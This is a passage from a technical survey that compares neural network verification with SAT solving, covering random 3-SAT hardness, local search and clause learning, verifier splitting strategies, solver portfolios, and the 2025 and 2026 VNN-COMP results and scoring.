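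Zhou and colleagues argue that clause learning has two disadvantages. A clause cannot tighten the bounds of subproblems that have not split on its neurons, and a SAT solver cannot use bound propagation to shorten a clause because it handles only Boolean variables. The example with y supports the first point. The second applies to NeuralSAT's algorithm as published, but it is too broad, since Planet and DeepCDCL both use linear programs to shorten their clauses. Neither disadvantage is a reason to give up a SAT-style search, because a verifier can add any clause it learns to the relaxation as a cut. They leave that combination to future work.

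## Which heuristics work on which instances

The gains from cuts, learned conflicts and better splits varied a lot between benchmarks. The performance of SAT solvers varies just as much, and some methods that do well on random formulas do badly on industrial ones. Researchers have studied these differences since the early 1990s, and some of their findings also apply to verification.

### The hardest random formulas

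Each clause of a random 3-SAT formula has three randomly chosen variables, each negated with probability ½. The difficulty of solving the formula depends mainly on its ratio of clauses to variables. As this ratio increases, large formulas change abruptly from almost always satisfiable to almost never satisfiable. *Relaxed Survey Propagation for The Weighted Maximum Satisfiability Problem* (2014) gives the conjectured threshold as 4.267.

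Solvers need the most time close to this threshold. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (2026) reports that MiniSat's median number of decisions on formulas with 75 variables was small at low ratios, peaked near 4.26 and then fell.

Each clause excludes an eighth of all assignments, so a formula with 100 variables and 427 clauses has an average of 2¹⁰⁰ × (7/8)⁴²⁷, or about 220,000, satisfying assignments. This average is misleading because many such formulas have none and a few have very many. When the ratio of clauses to variables is much lower, a solver can make several bad decisions and still find a solution. When it is much higher, the solver reaches contradictions after few decisions. Near the threshold, many assignments satisfy nearly all the clauses, and the solver often reaches a contradiction only deep in the search tree, which helps to explain the peak.

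This account may be incomplete. *What makes a phase transition?* (2010) states that the link between the threshold and hardness is not fully clear, and finds no comparable jump in how hard it is to count a formula's solutions.

### Local search on random formulas, clause learning on industrial ones

Local search starts from a complete assignment and flips one variable at a time to reduce the number of false clauses. The simplest version, hill climbing, makes only flips that lower this number. *Phase transition for Local Search on planted SAT* (Bulatov and Skvortsov, 2008) proves that, on random formulas built around a hidden solution, hill climbing almost always fails for large n if the ratio of clauses to variables is below about 7/6 × ln n, and almost always succeeds above that. For 1,000 variables this threshold is about 8, so large formulas of this kind with ratios around 4.27 are in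 the range where hill climbing almost always gets stuck.

Better versions such as WalkSAT pick a false clause and flip one of its variables, sometimes even if this makes other clauses false. They can solve satisfiable random formulas that are far too large for clause learning. According to *Solving satisfiability problems by fluctuations*, the solutions at very low ratios form one large connected cluster, so a search can reach them from many directions. Closer to the threshold, the solutions split into separate clusters, and *Relaxed Survey Propagation* gives this as the reason local search struggles there. Local search also cannot show that a formula is unsatisfiable.

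Clause learning can prove that a formula is unsatisfiable, but the resolution proofs it produces are too long on random formulas. Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved in 1988 that random unsatisfiable formulas with a fixed ratio of clauses to variables almost always need exponentially long resolution proofs.

Industrial formulas usually describe a system that engineers built from parts, such as a circuit. A clause learned about one part stays useful while the solver tries different values elsewhere, and VSIDS keeps the search on that part for a while. Local search does badly on these formulas because long chains of implications connect the variables, and flipping a variable at one end leaves some clause false until the search has flipped the rest of the chain.

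*Community Structure in Industrial SAT Instances* (2016) turns formulas into graphs to look for communities, which are groups of variables with many connections inside the group and few to the outside. Most industrial formulas split into clear communities, but random formulas do not. Learned clauses gradually destroy the communities, though each clause has very little effect.

The paper presents its findings as a step towards an explanation, and community structure alone probably doesn't provide a full one. Nathan Mull, Daniel Fremont and Sanjit Seshia showed in 2016 that SAT remains NP-hard on formulas with good community structure. They also found random formulas with clear communities that need exponentially long resolution proofs.

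### Margins in verification

Verification has no standard way of generating random trained networks, so it has no threshold like the 4.27 clauses per variable of random 3-SAT. But the size of the allowed change to the input plays a similar role. When an image may change only slightly, the property usually holds by a wide margin, and when it may change a lot, counterexamples are common. The difficult problems lie between these extremes.

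The margin is the smallest value of f over all allowed inputs, where f is again the output that is positive exactly when the property holds. Bunel and colleagues tested the effect of the margin using networks that classify handwritten digits from a few summary features. Their base network had 10 inputs and four layers of 25 neurons, and the property held with a margin of 1,000. They varied the number of inputs, the width, the depth and the margin, one at a time. The margins ranged from −10,000, where counterexamples are easy to find, to 10,000.

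Properties with a large positive or negative margin were easy, and those with a margin near zero were significantly harder. More inputs and wider layers also made the problems harder. All the solvers showed similar trends, which Bunel and colleagues took as a sign that hard properties are inherently hard and not just hard for one method.

Branch and bound makes this plausible. If a verifier splits input ranges and its lower bound on f over a box of width w is too low by at most w, then with a margin of m it can close every box narrower than m. Halving the margin may then require boxes half as wide in every direction, which means 2ᵈ times as many boxes for d inputs, or 32 times as many for the five inputs of ACAS Xu. This is a worst case, since only boxes where f is close to zero need to be that small. When f dips just below zero, the counterexamples fill only a tiny region, and the verifier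 may have to split almost as finely to find one.

### Unstable neurons and training

The number of unstable neurons matters too, and it can change without any change to the function the network computes. Take a neuron that is always active, with an input z between 1 and 3. Its output is z, which one can also write as

2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z).

Both new neurons have inputs between −1 and 1, so the verifier now has two unstable neurons where it had none. Only two of their four phase patterns allow more than one value of z, but bound propagation alone does not detect this.

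The Relusplitter benchmark in the yearly competition VNN-COMP takes problems from ACAS Xu and three sets of image networks, and makes stable neurons unstable without changing the function each network computes. In the 2025 tables published by Kaulen and colleagues, α,β-CROWN solved 171 of the 220 problems, PyRAT solved 77 and nnenum solved 24. Yet nnenum solved all 186 problems in the ordinary ACAS Xu benchmark. The image networks account for part of this difference, so the comparison is only a rough indication of how much the extra unstable neurons hurt performance.

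Training can also make verification easier. Xiao and colleagues trained networks to have sparse weights and stable ReLUs. Sparsity alone made some previously intractable problems tractable, and ReLU stability made verification a further 4 to 13 times faster. A verifier's speed on one network is therefore a poor guide to its speed on a network of the same size that was trained differently.

### Gradient attacks as local search

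For many verification problems that have a counterexample, a gradient attack finds one before the search starts. The usual attack, projected gradient descent, starts from a random allowed input and computes how f changes with each input value. It changes all the values slightly in the direction that lowers f, moves any that have left the allowed range back to its edge, and repeats. If f becomes negative, that input is a counterexample. If the attack fails, a counterexample may still exist, just as a formula may still be satisfiable when local search for SAT fails.

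A gradient-based attack has an advantage over flipping variables because one backward pass through the network computes how a small change to each input would affect the output. Such attacks also suit trained networks, since gradient descent produced the weights and counterexamples often fill a region of the input space.

Gradient attacks work much less well on networks built from formulas. When all inputs are near 0.5, every clause neuron outputs 0 and stays at 0 under small changes, so the gradient contains no information about the clauses. It comes only from the gadget neurons, which push each input towards 0 or 1, whichever is closer. By the time a clause neuron becomes active, the attack has chosen an assignment almost at random.

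VNN-COMP includes such networks in its SAT ReLU benchmark, which consists of 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable random 3-SAT formulas with 2 to 100 variables and one to five clauses per variable. SobolBox, which samples inputs and improves the best ones by local optimisation, found counterexamples for 10 of the satisfiable formulas in 2025. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA solved all 100 problems, although only NeuralSAT learns clauses. A fast tree search can evidently solve formulas of this size without learned clauses, so the formulas are too small to show whether clause learning helps on random formulas in this form.

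SoundnessBench uses trained networks with hidden counterexamples that attacks are likely to miss. In 2025, α,β-CROWN found all 50, NeuralSAT found 30 and CORA found none. α,β-CROWN's developers proposed the benchmark, which may have helped them prepare for it, but the result shows that a verifier can find counterexamples that a standard attack misses.

### Splitting inputs or neurons

When a network has few inputs, a verifier can split the input space into small boxes. Halving each of the five input ranges in an ACAS Xu problem three times gives 2¹⁵, or 32,768, boxes, each an eighth as wide as the original in every dimension. Smaller boxes tighten the bounds on every neuron, and the subproblems need no extra conditions on phases, so a GPU can process them in large batches. For an image with 784 pixels, halving every range once would give 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes, and halving the range of a single pixel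 changes the bounds very little.

Splitting on a neuron suits images better because the neuron's input depends on many pixels. The split divides the image space along that combination of pixels and removes the neuron's relaxation error in both halves. The verifier can also use scores such as BaBSR's to choose neurons that strongly affect f.

PyRAT follows this rule, splitting inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks. CORA splits both at once. TLL Verify Bench, a benchmark of networks with two inputs and up to 67 million parameters, illustrates the difference. In 2025, nnenum, which splits on ReLU phases, proved only one of the benchmark's 15 true properties, while α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT and CORA proved all 15. nnenum runs without a GPU, which could explain part of the gap.

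ACAS Xu can also be verified without input splitting. nnenum, which splits on ReLUs, solved every problem in the benchmark, some in under two seconds. Reluplex had needed 50 hours for one of the original properties. With 300 neurons and good bounds, splitting on either inputs or ReLUs works. On a network built from a SAT formula, the choice barely matters, because fixing the phase of ReLU(x − 0.5) is the same step as halving the range of x.

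### Portfolios and automatic configuration

If different solvers do well on different problems, one can run several of them or predict which will be fastest. SATzilla, a portfolio of SAT solvers, computes features of a formula, such as the ratio of clauses to variables, uses them to estimate each solver's running time, and starts the most promising one. It won several categories of the 2007 SAT competition.

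Matthias König and others looked for a similar opportunity in verification. They tested several CPU and GPU verifiers for local robustness on 79 networks, without tuning the verifiers for each benchmark. No verifier was best on all problems, and the strongest often complemented each other, as did those in the 2022 competition. For example, nnenum and PeregriNN were both competitive on fully connected networks, but each solved many problems the other could not.

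To measure this, König and others used the Shapley value, which amounts to dividing the credit for each solved problem equally among the verifiers that solve it. Suppose verifiers A and B solve the same 90 problems and C solves 10 others. Removing A from the portfolio would lose nothing, because B solves the same problems. The Shapley value still gives A and B 45 each. C gets only 10, although it is the only verifier whose removal would lose any problems.

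A portfolio can also combine different settings of a single solver. Mixed-integer solvers have many parameters, such as how much effort to spend on cuts, and their defaults are chosen for a wide range of problems. In 2022, König, Holger Hoos and Jan van Rijn automatically searched for settings that suit verification and combined several of them. This reduced average processor time by factors of up to 4.7 for MIPVerify and 10.3 for Venus, without any new verification technique.

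Such large gains from changing settings alone make small differences between verifiers hard to interpret. Tuning also helped α,β-CROWN more on the 2024 competition problems than learned cuts usually did in the BICCOS tests.

### The competition of 2025

VNN-COMP runs all tools on rented machines of equal cost. A tool gets 10 points for each correct answer and loses 150 for each wrong one. The organisers then scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark has 100.

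Seven tools finished in 2025. The table shows how many problems the five strongest general tools answered correctly on selected benchmarks. The second column gives the number of problems in each benchmark. The figures come from the organisers' alternative scoring, which accepts counterexamples that violate the property within a tolerance of one millionth.

| Benchmark (inputs) | Problems | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | CORA | nnenum |
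|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (5) | 186 | 186 | 186 | 185 | 183 | 186 |
| TLL Verify Bench (2) | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 | 18 |
| SAT ReLU (2–100) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 59 | 100 | 44 |
| safeNLP, sentences (30) | 1,080 | 1,080 | 1,070 | 978 | 982 | 976 |
| NN4Sys, computer systems (1–308) | 194 | 194 | 120 | 40 | – | 22 |
| MalBeWare, malware (about 4,000) | 150 | 150 | 146 | 139 | 97 | 137 |
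| CIFAR100 (3,072) | 200 | 129 | 112 | 86 | 10 | – |
| TinyImageNet (9,408) | 200 | 175 | 153 | 103 | 5 | – |

Under this scoring, α,β-CROWN had the highest score on all 16 benchmarks in the regular track. It tied with NeuralSAT on eight, including ACAS Xu and SAT ReLU, and won the other eight alone. A portfolio that chose one tool per benchmark would therefore have scored no higher than α,β-CROWN. This is consistent with König and others, because benchmark totals can hide differences on individual problems and because α,β-CROWN is already close to a portfolio. It contains attacks, both kinds of splitting, cuts and a mixed-integer solver, and its developers choose among them for each benchmark.

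Results were similar in the extended track, which used benchmarks that fewer than half of the teams had voted for. α,β-CROWN came first or tied for first on eight of the nine. One benchmark contains binarized networks for traffic signs, and α,β-CROWN was the only tool to score on it, with 43 counterexamples and no proofs. No entry used a SAT solver that handles counting constraints natively, as MiniSatCS does, so the competition did not test the method that worked best on binarized networks.

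Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools seem to be converging on GPU-based bound propagation with branch and bound. NeuralSAT uses the same approach but also learns clauses.

### What a ranking can hide

The scoring gives every benchmark the same weight, so one problem in cersyve, which has only 12, is worth over eight points in the final score, while one in safeNLP is worth less than a tenth of a point. Wrong answers can also outweigh many correct ones. On CIFAR100, NeuralSAT solved 26 more problems than PyRAT but scored lower because four of its answers were wrong.

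Rounding errors also affected the 2025 results. The organisers based the official places on a ranking with no tolerance, but they also published the alternative ranking with the small tolerance because some counterexamples broke the property on one machine but not on another. In the official ranking, NNV won CIFAR100 with 190 proofs, ahead of α,β-CROWN with 100 proofs and 29 counterexamples. The benchmark has only 200 problems, so the two tools earned points for opposite answers on at least 19 of them. With the small tolerance, 19 of NNV's answers counted as wrong and its score on the benchmark fell to zero. NNV probably used its statistical method there, which gives only probabilistic guarantees. The official ranking also credited NeuralSAT with 12 proofs on SoundnessBench, where every problem has a counterexample.

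A tool's ranking also depends partly on how well its method uses the hardware, since each team chooses between machines with a GPU and one with 64 processor cores. Tuning matters too, because the teams write the scripts that run their tools. Duong and colleagues, who reused these scripts for VeriStable, note that developers tailor them to each benchmark.

The selection of benchmark problems also affects the results. For CIFAR100, the α,β-CROWN team removed the problems that simple bound propagation can prove, which leaves a larger share where branching matters. Its vision transformer benchmark also leaves out problems for which a strong attack finds a counterexample. Such filtering makes sense for a competition, but the results then don't measure how often a user needs the advanced methods.

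### The 2026 results

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools and 3,618 scored problems. α,β-CROWN won again, followed by Vibecheck, PyRAT and NeuralSAT. Vibecheck, a new tool, combines optimised bound propagation, mixed-integer programming and branch and bound on a GPU. PyRAT splits inputs or neurons and tracks dependencies between neurons with zonotopes, a type of geometric shape. Among the top four, only NeuralSAT's description mentions clause learning.

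SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool, came ninth. It runs a gradient attack, then bound propagation with optimised slopes, and stops if neither settles the problem. It does no branching and ran on a machine without a GPU, but it finished ahead of four other tools, including nnenum. SuperSimple attempted every benchmark and nnenum only 12, so coverage probably contributed a lot to the ranking. Konstantin Kaulen built SuperSimple partly to identify benchmarks that have become so easy that they no longer distinguish between modern verifiers.

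The organisers also changed how they check counterexamples. The input must now satisfy its constraints exactly. If the network's output violates the property only if an error of 0.0001 is allowed, the tool gets full points, but the counterexample does not count against tools that gave the opposite answer, so contradictory answers can still both earn points.

NeuralSAT's fall from second to fourth place is weak evidence against clause learning, because the two competition reports list the same version of its code for both years. In the meantime, PyRAT had moved to a machine with a GPU, Vibecheck had entered, and seven benchmarks had moved from the extended to the regular track, including five on which NeuralSAT had not scored in 2025.
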